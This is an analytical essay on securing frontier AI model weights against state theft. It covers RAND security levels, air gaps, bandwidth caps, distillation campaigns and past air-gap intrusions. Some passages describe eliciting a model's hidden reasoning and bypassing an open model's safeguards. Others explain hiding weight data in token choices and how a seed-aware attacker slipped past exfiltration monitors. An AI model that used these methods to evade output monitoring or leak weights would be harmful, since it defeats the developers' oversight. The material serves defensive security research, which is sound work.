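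The same approach looks attractive for weights. Relying on a secure perimeter can lead people to neglect security inside it, so an intruder who gets through may meet little resistance. Isolated networks also tend to get security fixes late, because every update has to be carried in by hand, and researchers who find the network too slow will look for ways around it. A company with connected machines can fix a flaw on all of them within hours and monitor them for unusual behaviour in real time. Few employees need to read a full set of weights, so the gateway can block nearly everyone from doing so. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures, which don't require isolation, were enough.

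But RAND combines zero trust with isolation rather than treating them as alternatives. Its SL4 benchmark requires the strictest level of zero trust, along with physically separate storage and a hardware cap on output. The gateway is software, and a zero-day in it or in the system that issues identities would let attackers approve their own requests. Even then, a cable with limited bandwidth would slow the copying of the weights. A company can also check every request inside an isolated network, so isolation need not mean neglecting security within the network.

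Zero trust controls who can query a model, so it also doesn't limit what authorized users can learn from the answers. AI Frontiers points out that researchers have extracted chunks of an OpenAI model by querying it through the API. They were far from a complete copy, but an identity check would not have stopped them because they were allowed to send those queries.

Google's experience is only a rough guide to protecting weights. It had to protect the everyday work of tens of thousands of people who need email and the web, and an air gap would have made that work impossible. A small enclave for weights interferes with far fewer people. Even if Google has suffered no comparable theft since, that would be weak evidence about OC5 attackers, whose successes mostly stay secret. The zero-trust argument is persuasive when the attackers are criminals or when the alternative is to put a whole research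 staff behind a perimeter, but it is a much weaker reason to leave the weights themselves on a connected network when the attacker is a state.

### Walls that fail and walls that nobody builds

A former security professional made a harsher case in an online debate about RAND's levels. The other side had proposed that security should have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of preventing theft of the weights for two years, even if stealing them were one of China's three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year. The critic thought this target unreasonable for any file that is in use, and said that RAND's list omits many standard spying techniques. The critic also argued that even perfect enforcement of a company's security rules would be enough only if the rules themselves were perfect.

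The critic also doubted that companies would do what RAND asks. In the critic's experience, clients would demand a very high level of assurance, learn that only one measure could provide it, refuse that measure, and then install something much weaker and call it equivalent. The critic expected AI companies to refuse both isolation and strict supply chain control. RAND's allowance for limited outside connections to a "completely isolated network" looked to the critic like the start of this process.

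The critic said the measures might well be needed but that nobody would get them, so this is not an argument that isolation is unnecessary.

The prediction about weak substitutes is worth taking seriously because the SL5 Task Force's draft lets a company certify its own buildings, set its own threshold for which models to protect, and choose which SCIF rules to follow. Each provision has sensible reasons behind it, but a company under commercial pressure could use all three to claim SL5 while building something much less secure. The label could then be worse than none if it led executives to train a model they would otherwise have postponed. An outside inspection and a published list of omitted measures would make this misuse harder.

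A weaker argument is that physical isolation is useless because a state can get past it. Security that sometimes fails can still prevent many thefts. If isolation cut each attempt's chance of success from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts would succeed would fall from about 87 per cent to about 18 per cent.

Isolation might also reduce the number of attempts. Suppose that only an OC5 operation, which states mount rarely, had any hope of reaching the weights, and that a state tried five times with a one-in-ten chance each time. It would succeed at least once about 41 per cent of the time. No company would be happy with that, but it is less than half the original risk. (All these chances are invented, and real attempts are not independent, since one undiscovered flaw could serve for all of them.)

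Delaying a theft also helps, because a thief who needs an extra year may end up with an outdated model. An attacker who has to recruit an employee or enter a building is also more likely to be exposed than one working remotely from abroad, and an owner who notices in time can stop the transfer.

The critic's argument is stronger for the long run, because attackers will put more effort into stealing more valuable weights. The critic's opponent accepted this, and expected that a company whose AI made research ten times faster would soon need something stronger than SL5. A barrier that costs $100 million to defeat will deter a state only while the state values the weights at less than that.

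The critic preferred to focus on limiting the damage after a theft, but doubted that companies would do this either, because they would first have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

### Copying a model from its answers

The economic objection is that a rival may not need the weights to copy a model's abilities. In distillation, the rival opens accounts with the company's service and sends questions that draw out a particular skill, such as writing software. It saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. It can also have the company's model grade the rival model's work and use the grades in training. If this transfers most of the ability, the weights can lose much of their value even if they are never stolen.

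American AI companies made several detailed accusations of this kind in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Among other requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

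In June, Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had gone further in extracting responses from Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that the campaign used almost 25,000 accounts and held more than 28.8 million conversations between 22 April and 5 June. That averages about 26 conversations per account per day, which a busy legitimate customer might easily have. A limit on each account would therefore do little to stop such a campaign, and the company has to spot the pattern across thousands of accounts.

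In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported a different technique. The operators targeted the models' protected reasoning, the internal record of how a model works through a task, which OpenAI withholds from customers. They manipulated their exchanges with the models to draw it out, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. This is also a bad sign for sealed hardware, because its designers propose withholding the reasoning as one way to limit what answers reveal.

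The NSA, CISA and FBI made the most sweeping accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy. The US agencies said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

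An output cap sized to protect weights would do little to stop distillation. If the average answer were 10 kilobytes, or well over a thousand words, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have totaled about 130 gigabytes, far less than a leading model's weights. The answers also go out through the service that the model's developer is trying to sell.

There are reasons to be cautious about these accounts. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic says it matched some of the traffic to particular Moonshot and DeepSeek staff. OpenAI also blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign it found, but *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the company offered no hard evidence. The agencies' advisory lists Claude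 Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025.

The Global Times article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research dean at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls Anthropic's accusations an attempt to hold back China's progress and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. Anthropic agrees that the technique has legitimate uses, but objects to fraudulent accounts and violations of terms of service.

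It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic measured its contribution. Nathan Lambert's AI newsletter, Interconnects, attributes Kimi K3 to Moonshot's skill at scaling up known methods with far fewer resources than its American rivals. For the sceptic, weights lose their exclusive value whether a rival catches up by copying a model's answers or by doing good research.

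### How far behind the free models are

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. If such a model is nearly as good as the best closed one, a state has less reason to steal the closed model's weights. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on an index of general ability.

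On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements mostly give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months on its general index since January 2026. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, found it similar overall to a closed model from the previous December, a gap of about six months.

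*How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open ones were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide, and Raschka's three-month figure may be too short.

Theft seems at first like a poor investment, even if open-weight models trail the best models by six months. An operation at RAND's OC5 level may take years and cost up to $1 billion. A state that waited six months could download a comparable model for free, without risking a diplomatic crisis.

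However, a spy agency would be unlikely to spend years on stealing a single file. It would set up lasting access, through a recruited employee or a hidden flaw, and take each new model as the company finished it. This would keep it at the frontier permanently instead of giving it a single six-month advantage. A stolen copy also has all of the model's skills, whereas distillation captures only those the rival thought to ask about, and the rival still has to pay for training.

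### Facts that would defeat the economic objection

The objection would fail if open models fell well behind, but so far they have not. On Raschka's measure, leading open models from 2024 to 2026 were between 64 and 175 days behind at release, with no steady trend. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed to between four and seven months, from between six and ten months through most of 2025.

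However, measuring the gap in months can be misleading, because a three-month gap represents a larger difference in ability if AI progress accelerates. The four-month lag that Epoch AI reports already corresponds to about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap could also widen if AI companies learn to block distillation, or if Chinese companies stop publishing their best weights. A company deciding whether to build an enclave should therefore consider how large the gap is likely to be when the building opens, several years from now.

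The objection would also fail for a company with a much stronger model that it does not sell. Raschka compares only publicly available models, and notes that AI companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A rival also cannot distil a model it cannot query. The SL5 Task Force has this kind of model in mind, kept on a company's own network for research. The economic objection is therefore much stronger for models already on sale than for those the draft is mainly meant to protect.

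A model that automates research could also be worth far more than its lead in months suggests. Suppose it triples the speed of a company's research. In the three months before a rival builds an equally good model, the company does work that would have taken nine months at the old pace, and by then it has a better model. A thief who took the weights on the first day could keep up. Aschenbrenner fears the theft of an automated researcher for this reason, but his argument depends on the speed-up being real. If progress depends mainly on having enough chips for experiments, thousands of extra AI researchers would help much less, and a thief with few chips would gain little.

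A company can tell whether it has such a model, which outsiders usually can't, so it can judge better than its critics whether the objection applies. But it also has a financial interest in deciding that the objection applies, because it would then avoid paying for an isolated facility.

Finally, the objection would fail for any dangerous ability that open models lack. A general index can obscure such a gap, because an open model may be only slightly behind on average and still lack one particularly harmful ability. Raschka's index, for instance, does not show whether open models could help someone make a biological weapon.

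The evidence is best for hacking, an ability that has already spread. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. By September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) had found strong abilities of the same kind in Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3, as they report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in their simulated tests, so someone who wanted a hacking model without safeguards no longer needed to steal one.

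The open model GLM-5.3 is still six to seven months behind closed models, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, it completed three of 13 complex attacks at least once, the best result the firm had seen from an open model but short of the leading models.

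A few months' head start can be valuable. Fasano and colleagues report that while Mythos Preview was restricted, the organisations Anthropic trusted with it found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, so they have a reason to present the restriction as a success, and finding a vulnerability doesn't make it less harmful until someone repairs it. But if a hostile state had stolen the weights in April, it could have begun searching the same software before the defenders had finished.

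## How fast stolen weights could leave

If a model is only a few months ahead of its competitors, its lead is worth stealing only if the thief gets the weights before they catch up. Whether a company must cut the network connection or can just limit its bandwidth therefore depends largely on the size of the weight file and the speed of the connection.

### Twenty years or forty months

An intruder with full use of a 10-gigabit-per-second link, an ordinary speed in a data centre, could copy 2 terabytes (TB) of model weights in about 27 minutes. The 2 TB figure is only an illustration, because AI companies rarely publish the sizes of their best models.

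RAND suggests an SL4 cap of 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. That would let out 100 gigabytes (GB) a year, so a full copy would take 20 years. Spread evenly over the year, this is about 25,000 bits a second, slower than a dial-up modem of the mid-1990s. The hardware has to limit the link to that speed at all times. If software only kept a running total on a fast cable, a thief who disabled the counter could take a full copy in 27 minutes.

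At SL5, RAND allows 50 GB a month to leave an isolated network. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL5 must also keep to the 5 per cent limit, and stealing the same file would still take 20 years. Under the monthly allowance alone, it would take 40 months. That allowance adds up to 600 GB a year, which is 5 per cent of 12 TB, so it is the stricter limit only for models larger than 12 TB.

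A cap also has to apply to everyone's combined output. RAND illustrates its SL3 limit of 1 per cent a year with a quota of 1 GB a month for each of perhaps 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need 167 years to remove 2 TB. But together the quotas allow 50 GB a month, which is 30 times the 1 per cent limit, so an intruder who controlled all 50 accounts would need only 40 months. The same problem arises with servers. If 10,000 of them each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights, no single server sends out an unusual amount of data.

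### Smaller files and pocket-sized drives

The 20-year figure applies only if the thief wants the whole file. Developers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, but RAND notes that versions rounded to 4 bits still perform decently. Rounding would shrink the 2 TB file to 500 GB. Many models are also "mixtures of experts", which contain many sub-networks and use only some of them for any given word. RAND warns that a quarter of such a model might be enough for dangerous capabilities. A quarter of the rounded file is 125 GB, which would take 15 months to steal under the 5 per cent cap and two and a half months under the monthly allowance alone.

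RAND recommends setting the cap as if the model were at least ten times smaller than it is. The company in the example would then allow 5 per cent of 200 GB, or 10 GB a year, and the reduced copy would take more than 12 years to steal. The margin is sensible but partly a guess about future compression methods.

Smaller models are harder to protect with rate limits. Suppose a future model with dangerous abilities fits into 20 GB. Under the fixed allowance, a thief could copy it out in 12 days. With a 5 per cent cap, the theft would still take 20 years, but the company could send out only 1 GB of output a year. That is about 16 tokens a second for all its users together, who would still need answers as long as those from a larger model. RAND accepts that rate limits may stop being workable if small models become dangerous enough to protect.

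A slow connection does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. A 2 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, and a person can carry it out of a building in minutes. The isolated room that RAND offers as an option at SL3 works only if people can take out little more than they can remember or write down. RAND expects that ensuring nobody is carrying a digital device will become harder.

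### Keys, short secrets and the value of having no link

An encryption key is typically 256 bits long, or 32 bytes. No usable cap would delay it noticeably.

| Way out | Full copy (2 TB) | Reduced copy (125 GB) | 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted 10-gigabit link | 27 minutes | Under 2 minutes | Under a second |
| Link capped at 5 per cent a year | 20 years | 15 months | Under a second |
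| Approved discs, 50 GB a month | 40 months | Two and a half months | One disc |
| Hidden signal, 1,000 bits a second | About 500 years | 32 years | Under a second |

The last row is a hypothetical case in which malware sends data out through stray signals at 1,000 bits a second, a speed that is again only illustrative. At that rate, a page of notes about a training method would take less than half a minute to send. Sending the full weights within six months would require a signal about a thousand times faster that went unnoticed the whole time. Shielding therefore matters mainly for keys and other short secrets. It can also help protect the weights indirectly, because a thief who already has an encrypted copy on a stolen drive needs only the key.

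Judging by these numbers, removing the link altogether protects against bulk theft over the network only slightly better than a tight cap enforced by hardware, because a thief who needs 20 years to copy the weights ends up with a model that nobody wants.

Removing the link protects small secrets, such as keys, passwords and research methods, better than an output cap does, because it closes their easiest route out. It also stops an outsider from sending live commands to malware inside, which a cap doesn't do, and protects the company if somebody sets the cap too high or installs it badly.

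### Research traffic and mass service

A cap is practical only if honest users need much less data than the thief does. Text takes roughly two bytes per token, so 100 GB a year is enough for 50 billion tokens. Shared among 1,000 researchers, that is about 137,000 tokens each per day, or some 100,000 words, which is more than anyone reads.

But about 30 AI agents working around the clock would use up the whole allowance if each produced 50 tokens a second. A company with thousands of agents would have to keep most of their output inside the barrier and send out only results, as the SL5 Task Force proposes for its weight enclaves.

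A popular commercial service couldn't operate under such a cap. One that sends customers a million tokens a second (a hypothetical but plausible figure) sends out about 173 GB a day. For a 2 TB model, that would use up the annual allowance of 5 per cent in 14 hours and match the size of the weights in under 12 days. RAND's SL4 design permits a connection to customers, but under this cap the model could serve only a few dozen of them at once.

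RAND's experts disagree about output caps, perhaps partly because a cap that researchers reading answers would barely notice would cripple a mass-market service.

### Anthropic's outbound controls

Anthropic serves customers on a large scale, and its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary" controls on outbound bandwidth from the environments that hold its model weights. The company considered these controls more experimental than the other measures it introduced with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. An early benefit was that staff had to learn what data was leaving and why, which made suspicious traffic easier to recognise.

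Anthropic hoped eventually to set the bandwidth limits so low that even an intruder who had compromised much of the company would struggle to remove the weights before somebody noticed. This is a more modest aim than a 20-year delay, since it depends on the security team detecting and blocking the theft in time. Anthropic added that it might one day have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, and that the bandwidth controls were a step towards this.

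Later accounts show some progress but give no speeds. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that the controls made stealing "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The company's next report, in August, still listed them, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of that report. The blogger noted that Anthropic had blacked out its caveats on six of the ten controls listed. Both Anthropic reports excluded attacks by states that specifically target the company, so Anthropic does not claim that its limits would hold against OC5.

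At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, so data can leave only by routes that somebody has allowed. This removes many ways out, but it doesn't limit how much data an allowed route carries, and the model's answers to customers have to leave by one. Outsiders can't work out how long a theft would take without knowing how fast those routes carry data.

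### Checking answers for hidden data

A company that can't tightly cap its traffic can instead check whether the model's answers are genuine. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over the server that runs the model. The attacker hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers, and an accomplice posing as a customer collects them.

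The trick works because a language model usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence. It gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number decides between them. An attacker can make that choice deliberately instead, with "big" standing for a 0 and "large" for a 1, and the answer still reads naturally.

But the random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the company records each question, answer and seed, a separate trusted server can repeat the calculation and see which token the model should have chosen. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the server already has the whole text and can examine every position at once. The server also needs to check only a random sample of answers, as long as the attacker can't predict which ones.

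Uncompromised machines don't always produce the same token, however. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and this can change the result when two tokens are nearly tied. Rinberg and colleagues found that this left more than one possible token at about 2 per cent of positions. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can hide data only at those positions. A position where the checker would accept two tokens can carry one bit, and a position where it would accept four can carry two. Adding up these bits gives an upper limit on the hidden data, however the attacker encodes it.

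In tests on a model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues held that ceiling below 0.5 per cent of the traffic, which would slow a theft by a factor of more than 200. Stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The theft in the earlier example would take more than six years instead of 12 days, though the reduced 125 GB copy could still leave in about five months.

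The 200-fold figure probably overstates the method's benefit a little. It is based on a thief who fills every byte of traffic with stolen data, which much simpler filters might catch. A thief whose answers had to read naturally would be slower even without the method. False alarms are a more practical difficulty. Rinberg and colleagues report a rate of under 1 per cent in one place and 0.01 per cent in another. Even the lower rate would mean about 100 false alarms a second if a company checked every token on a service producing a million tokens a second. They left open how a company should combine the evidence from many tokens.

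Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) studied that problem in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*. (Warr, who works at Anthropic, also worked on the 2025 study.) They first tried sounding an alarm at the first token the earlier method classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every honest stream of answers and always missed a simple attacker who didn't know the seed.

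Their own monitor evaluates whole answers. It estimates from honest traffic how often an answer contains a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, then keeps a running score that rises when such answers become too common. The chance of a false alarm stays below 1 per cent however long the monitor runs, provided that traffic continues to resemble that honest traffic. On four models, it caught the simple attacker in every trial, typically within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms.

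An attacker who knew the seed did much better by changing tokens only where the leading candidates were nearly tied. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caught every attempt at 0.026 bits per token on one model, but on another they caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits. At 0.030 bits per token, the million-token service would leak the full 2 TB in about 17 years and the reduced copy in about one. A 256-bit key would need fewer than 8,500 tokens, or a handful of long answers. The researchers acknowledge that their method can slow bulk theft but doesn't protect small secrets.

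All these tests used open models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the amount of honest disagreement varied a good deal with the model and the software running it, so a company would have to measure its own. It would also have to allow for an accomplice who picks unusual questions, because the guarantee about false alarms applies only to ordinary ones. The check can't detect distillation, because the answers a distiller collects are genuine.

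Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the attacker can't use stray signals or steal the hardware, and that the logs and the checking server can be trusted. The checking server needs a trusted copy of the model, which gives a thief another place to steal the weights from. They suggest that a company could air-gap this server. That would be much easier than air-gapping the whole service, because the checking server doesn't handle customer requests.

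## What attacks on isolated and connected networks show

Isolating a network or capping the bandwidth of its outside connection protects weights only if the measure works as designed. Attackers have been getting into isolated networks for about two decades, and researchers have described some of these attacks in detail. Comparing them with break-ins at connected organisations gives some idea of how much isolation limits state attackers and which attacks remain possible.

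### Malware behind the gap

In October 2008, an NSA analyst noticed that a program inside the US military's classified networks was trying to contact a computer outside. The program, Agent.btz, was malware that spread by copying itself onto thumb drives. It had reached the networks for both secret and top-secret material. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that somebody in Afghanistan probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never found the one that started the infection.

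The clean-up took nearly 14 months. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that Agent.btz had contacted its controllers or delivered any secrets. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) reports that an officer involved in the clean-up was less sure, saying it was unclear how much the worm had collected and whether any of it got out. The networks had very limited links to the internet, which would have made the worm hard for spies to use.

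The Pentagon blamed a foreign intelligence service, and in 2016 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security linked the Agent.btz worm to Russian intelligence. Some of the troops who fought it had doubted that a state was behind it, and the security company Symantec had rated its family of worms a very low risk. Whoever wrote it, simple malware crossed the air gap because people carried drives across it. The military was also poorly prepared to respond. The head of US Strategic Command asked how many computers were on the network and still had no answer a month later.

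Stuxnet, which attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, took far more skill. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two versions. The earlier one took over the controllers of the centrifuges' protection system and was designed to raise the gas pressure until the rotors broke. The later, simpler one changed the rotors' speed. Iran's centrifuges already failed so often that a few more breakdowns would not have looked like sabotage.

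The attackers reached the Natanz plant through its suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Stuxnet Was First Aimed at Five Iranian Industrial Firms* reports that Stuxnet's 2009 and 2010 versions first infected five of the plant's contractors. According to a press report cited by RAND, the attackers set up front companies to get one mechanic into Natanz with a USB device. The exact route is still uncertain, and Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* notes that some researchers doubt that Stuxnet got in on a USB stick.

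Somebody uploaded the earlier version to an online malware scanner in 2007, but no anti-virus company understood it. The operation came to light only in 2010, when VirusBlokAda, a security company in Belarus, found a later version spreading to removable drives through an unpatched flaw, according to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010). MCPmag's *Stuxnet Worm Targets Iran Facilites* (2011) reports that the worm had infected more than 100,000 computers worldwide by the end of September 2010. How much damage it did at Natanz is unclear. Langner points out that nobody has said how many controllers it infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded there in 2009 could have had another cause.

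Stuxnet is strong evidence that a state can get working code into an air-gapped network. It is poor evidence about whether a state could steal data from one, because the attackers had to bring in only about half a megabyte and needed to get little or no data out.

Espionage by the group GoldenJackal is a closer parallel to stealing weights. The security company ESET found the group's tools at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019 and 2021, and at a government body in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. At the embassy, each step depended on somebody carrying a USB drive between an internet-connected computer and an isolated one. Malware on the connected computer copied itself onto the drive, probably disguised as a folder. When the user opened the folder on the isolated computer, the malware installed itself and wrote a description of the machine onto the drive.

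Back at the connected computer, the malware sent this description to the attackers and downloaded programs for the isolated machine. That machine ran them automatically the next time the drive was plugged in. Any stolen files reached the attackers only after the drive was carried back to the connected computer.

ESET did not learn how the attackers first got in, and it never saw the component that copied files off the isolated computers, so the amount they took is unknown. It recognised the 2019 attack only after finding the group's newer tools in 2022. It could not tie the group to a particular state, though one clue suggests the developers speak Russian.

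### How attackers cross a gap

ESET (2021) reviewed the 17 publicly known toolkits that attackers had built over 15 years to attack isolated networks. All of them spied on their targets, ran on Windows and used USB drives to move data across the air gap. More than three-quarters relied on malicious shortcut files or on the Windows feature that starts a program when somebody plugs in a drive. ESET found no confirmed case of an attacker using hidden radio, sound or light signals, which researchers have studied a lot.

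About half of the tools searched for certain files and copied them to a drive, but could not receive new commands from the attackers. Most of the others accepted only a few commands. A small number had no link to the internet and needed an accomplice on site to load the drive and collect the results.

Some of the remedies are cheap. RAND's SL4 benchmark already tells staff to remove USB ports or fill them with epoxy, which would have blocked every tool on ESET's list as designed. AI clusters also mostly run Linux, for which ESET found no such tools. But the list reflects what attackers have needed so far, and they had little reason to try anything harder while offices let people carry drives to isolated Windows computers. An AI company that blocks drives still has to bring in data, software and chips, and a well-funded state would study those routes instead.

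An air gap can also fail without an attack. Many secret and top-secret networks run automatic tests that try to send data to the internet. One expert told RAND that unintended connections occurred about 300 times a year on such networks. RAND doesn't say whether that figure is for one network or all of them, or how long the connections lasted, so the number is only a rough indication of how often air gaps fail.

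Even a brief accidental connection could matter, since an intruder could copy the 2 TB model in the earlier example over a 10-gigabit link in 27 minutes. If hardware inside the air gap also limited outbound data to RAND's suggested SL4 cap, the intruder would get about 5 megabytes in that time. This is a good reason to combine an air gap with a limit on outbound data, as the SL5 Task Force does around its weight enclaves.

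Attackers can also try to get staff to break a system's isolation. RAND describes how they might disrupt an essential service so that staff, hurrying to repair it, connect a debugging device to the isolated system.

### Break-ins at connected organisations

In May and June 2023, a group linked to China read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador in Beijing, at 22 organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US investigation, the group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a secret key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens, the digital passes that show a user has already logged in. The group could use the key to make its own tokens. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw allowed the group to open business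 and government mailboxes too. The key and the flaw together gave it access to almost any account on Microsoft's hosted email service worldwide.

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did, because its security team had written its own alert using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a premium service. Microsoft came up with 46 theories about the theft of the key, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained it.

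The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Storm-0558's intrusion at Microsoft was preventable and that other cloud providers had controls Microsoft lacked, so the case doesn't prove that a state would defeat the best-run connected system. But it does expose a weakness in zero trust, which relies on checking each request. Storm-0558 passed those checks by forging proof of identity. Researchers link the same group to Operation Aurora, the campaign that led Google to adopt zero trust.

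The SolarWinds attack of 2020, which the US government attributes to Russian intelligence, is harder to blame on one company's carelessness. The attackers hid malicious code in an update to network management software made by SolarWinds, a US company, and its customers installed the update. RAND lists Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, the Pentagon and the US cybersecurity agency CISA among those affected. Several of these organisations take security very seriously, but they trusted a supplier that the attackers had already breached.

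### What a gap changes

The known attacks differ most in how the attackers got access and what they could do once inside:

| | Isolated network | Connected network |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Somebody has to carry in a drive, device or program | A stolen key or software flaw may work from abroad |
| Sending a new command | Waits for the next drive, and is impossible with about half the known tools | Takes seconds |
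| Reach of one success | Usually the machines that share drives or an internal network | Could be many organisations at once |
| Taking data out | Limited by what people carry across | Limited by the speed of the connection |

Losing live control is a serious handicap for a thief. An intruder in an unfamiliar network has to find the weights, get permission to read them and adapt when something goes wrong. Attackers using a one-way tool must plan for all of this before they release it. Stuxnet's makers planned their attack using detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz. An AI company that changes its software every week would be harder to plan for.

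None of these attacks is known to have taken nearly as much data as a leading model contains. If the State Department's emails averaged 100 kilobytes, the 60,000 that Storm-0558 downloaded would total 6 GB, or 0.3 per cent of a 2 TB model. But the group took what it wanted to read, and the connection could probably have carried far more.

An air gap alone doesn't limit how much data can leave either. Suppose staff carry an almost empty 64 GB drive out of an isolated network every working day. Hidden malware could use it to remove the full 2 TB in 32 trips, or six to seven weeks, and the reduced 125 GB copy in two days. Isolation therefore protects weights much better when combined with strict rules about what people may carry out, such as RAND's limit of 50 GB a month on approved discs.

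Isolation also gives defenders more chances to notice an intruder. On an ordinary network, one more program contacting the internet attracts little attention. No program on a classified network should do this, so the NSA's analyst could tell that something was wrong. Staff can also inspect every drive and disc carried in or out.

Defenders still have to monitor an isolated network to catch intruders, however. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send back over the internet, and isolated computers send none. SecurityWeek notes that one tool on ESET's list dates from 2005 but nobody described it publicly until 2014. By contrast, the State Department caught Storm-0558 within weeks because it had good logs and an alert. A spy may find it easier to hide on an isolated network that nobody monitors than on a connected one with a capable security team.

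### Code and equipment from suppliers

An air gap does little to keep out malicious code in products that the company chooses to install. If a SolarWinds customer had used the altered software on an isolated network, an employee would have carried the update in. The attackers would then have struggled to send commands to the code or collect what it found. The code might still have damaged equipment or corrupted a model, or remained in place until someone accidentally connected the network. Isolation therefore makes theft through a compromised supplier much harder but gives less protection from sabotage.

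Security equipment can be compromised too. RAND recounts how the CIA and German intelligence secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and for decades had access to secrets from dozens of countries that had bought the machines to protect their messages. An AI company that joins isolated sites with encrypted links takes a similar risk with the maker of its encryption devices. The SL5 Task Force's rule of using at least two manufacturers reduces this risk, unless the same state has compromised both.

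The air gap also has to cover the building's own systems. RAND cites advice from national security experts that low-tech infrastructure, including heating and cooling systems, is full of security flaws. AI data centres need a lot of cooling. If the cooling controls connect both to the internet and to the machines that hold the weights, those machines are not isolated.

### Attacks that never become public

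As RAND warns, most advanced state operations never become public, so many attacks are missing from all this evidence. Three of the 17 toolsets in ESET's review are known only from leaked documents, and ESET has never found a copy of any of them in use. The Langner Group's *Langner's final Stuxnet analysis comes with surprises* (2013) argues that nobody would have discovered the stealthier version of Stuxnet if the attackers had not released the later one.

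Successful defences are also missing from the public record. A government that catches a spy trying to cross an air gap has good reason not to disclose it, and a state that decides a network is too hard to attack won't announce the decision. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from 17 sets of tools in 15 years without knowing how many isolated networks states have tried to enter. The connected cases are also biased, because a breach that affects thousands of customers is more likely to become public than one inside a single secret facility.

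Even so, the known cases show that a network gap is not sufficient against a capable state. They are weaker evidence that a gap is necessary, because a connected system that withstood the same attackers would not appear in a list of breaches.

They also support the more limited claim that a gap makes attacks take more resources. ESET says that only well-resourced, persistent groups have so far built tools specifically for isolated networks. A gap with sensible rules about drives should therefore stop most criminals and make a state work harder, though without such rules even an unsophisticated worm like Agent.btz can get across.

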